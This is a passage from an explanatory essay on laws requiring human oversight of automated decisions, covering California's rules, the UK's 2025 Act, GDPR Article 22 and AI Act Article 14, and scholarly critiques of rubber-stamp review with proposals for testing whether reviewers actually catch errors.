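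California's laws focus on the part people play in these decisions. In 2026 the state banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire someone, a year after the governor vetoed a broader bill. Such a ban achieves little if a manager can comply by just clicking to approve the AI's decision. The state's privacy rules are more precise. From January 2027, they apply to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, and a person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

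Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means, and the strict conditions apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. People still have the right to receive information about a decision, obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome. Under the Act, a decision is automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. That seems to address a bank whose staff merely pass on a score, although the Act does not specify how much reliance makes a decision automated.

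### Whether required oversight protects anyone

All these rules rely to some extent on a person who can intervene. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper and found two faults in them. The policies depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people often can't. Having an overseer also makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it and then blame the overseer for the harm.

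Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to companies' misleading claims about the environment. They trace the phrase to remotely steered machines, which send information to a person and receive instructions back. Most decision systems have no such loop. A person "in the loop" may then only receive information, while readers imagine that she is in control. They suggest asking what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.

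This is a good test, but the experiments on reviewers show why an organisation should not assume it would pass. People still have GDPR protection when a human takes part in the decision, although Wilson and colleagues suggest they do not. The right to see one's data applies either way, and after the SCHUFA judgment a human signature does not always take a decision outside Article 22.

Different laws require different kinds of human involvement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person's role to a gate or a switch. With a gate, nothing happens until the person acts, as when every refusal needs an officer's signature. With a switch, the system runs by itself, but the person can stop or correct it. Many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch and a person who is prepared and able to use it.

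An officer who signs every refusal without reading it corrects nothing, even though no refusal leaves the bank without her signature. So a bank can avoid Article 22 by adding a signature and still fall far short of the oversight that Article 14 requires. Baum and Laux also ask whether a person forms her judgement independently or through the system. An officer who sees the forecast before the file is less useful as an independent check, even if she has full authority to overrule the forecast.

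Gaube and colleagues defend oversight but concede that it can easily fail. Badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and researchers do not yet fully understand what makes oversight effective. Gaube and colleagues propose judging it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also divide the work among several people. A radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might look for declining accuracy across many scans, and a compliance officer who reads patients' reports could order the hospital to retrain the system.

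For an opaque network, the developer's kind of review seems the most promising, because some errors show up only across many cases. A loan officer who sees one refusal at a time is unlikely to notice that the network penalises higher incomes, but an analyst who compares a thousand forecasts with the applicants' incomes would see it at once. But the framework is a proposal, without evidence that hospitals or banks organised this way make fewer mistakes.

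Green proposes a stricter remedy, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works before it adopts the system. Article 14 does not require this. It requires a design that people can oversee effectively, but sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch. A bank could measure that share by giving its officers, among their ordinary work, some files of past borrowers with forecasts it knows to be wrong. Telling the officers afterwards which errors they missed would also give them feedback that real refusals never provide.
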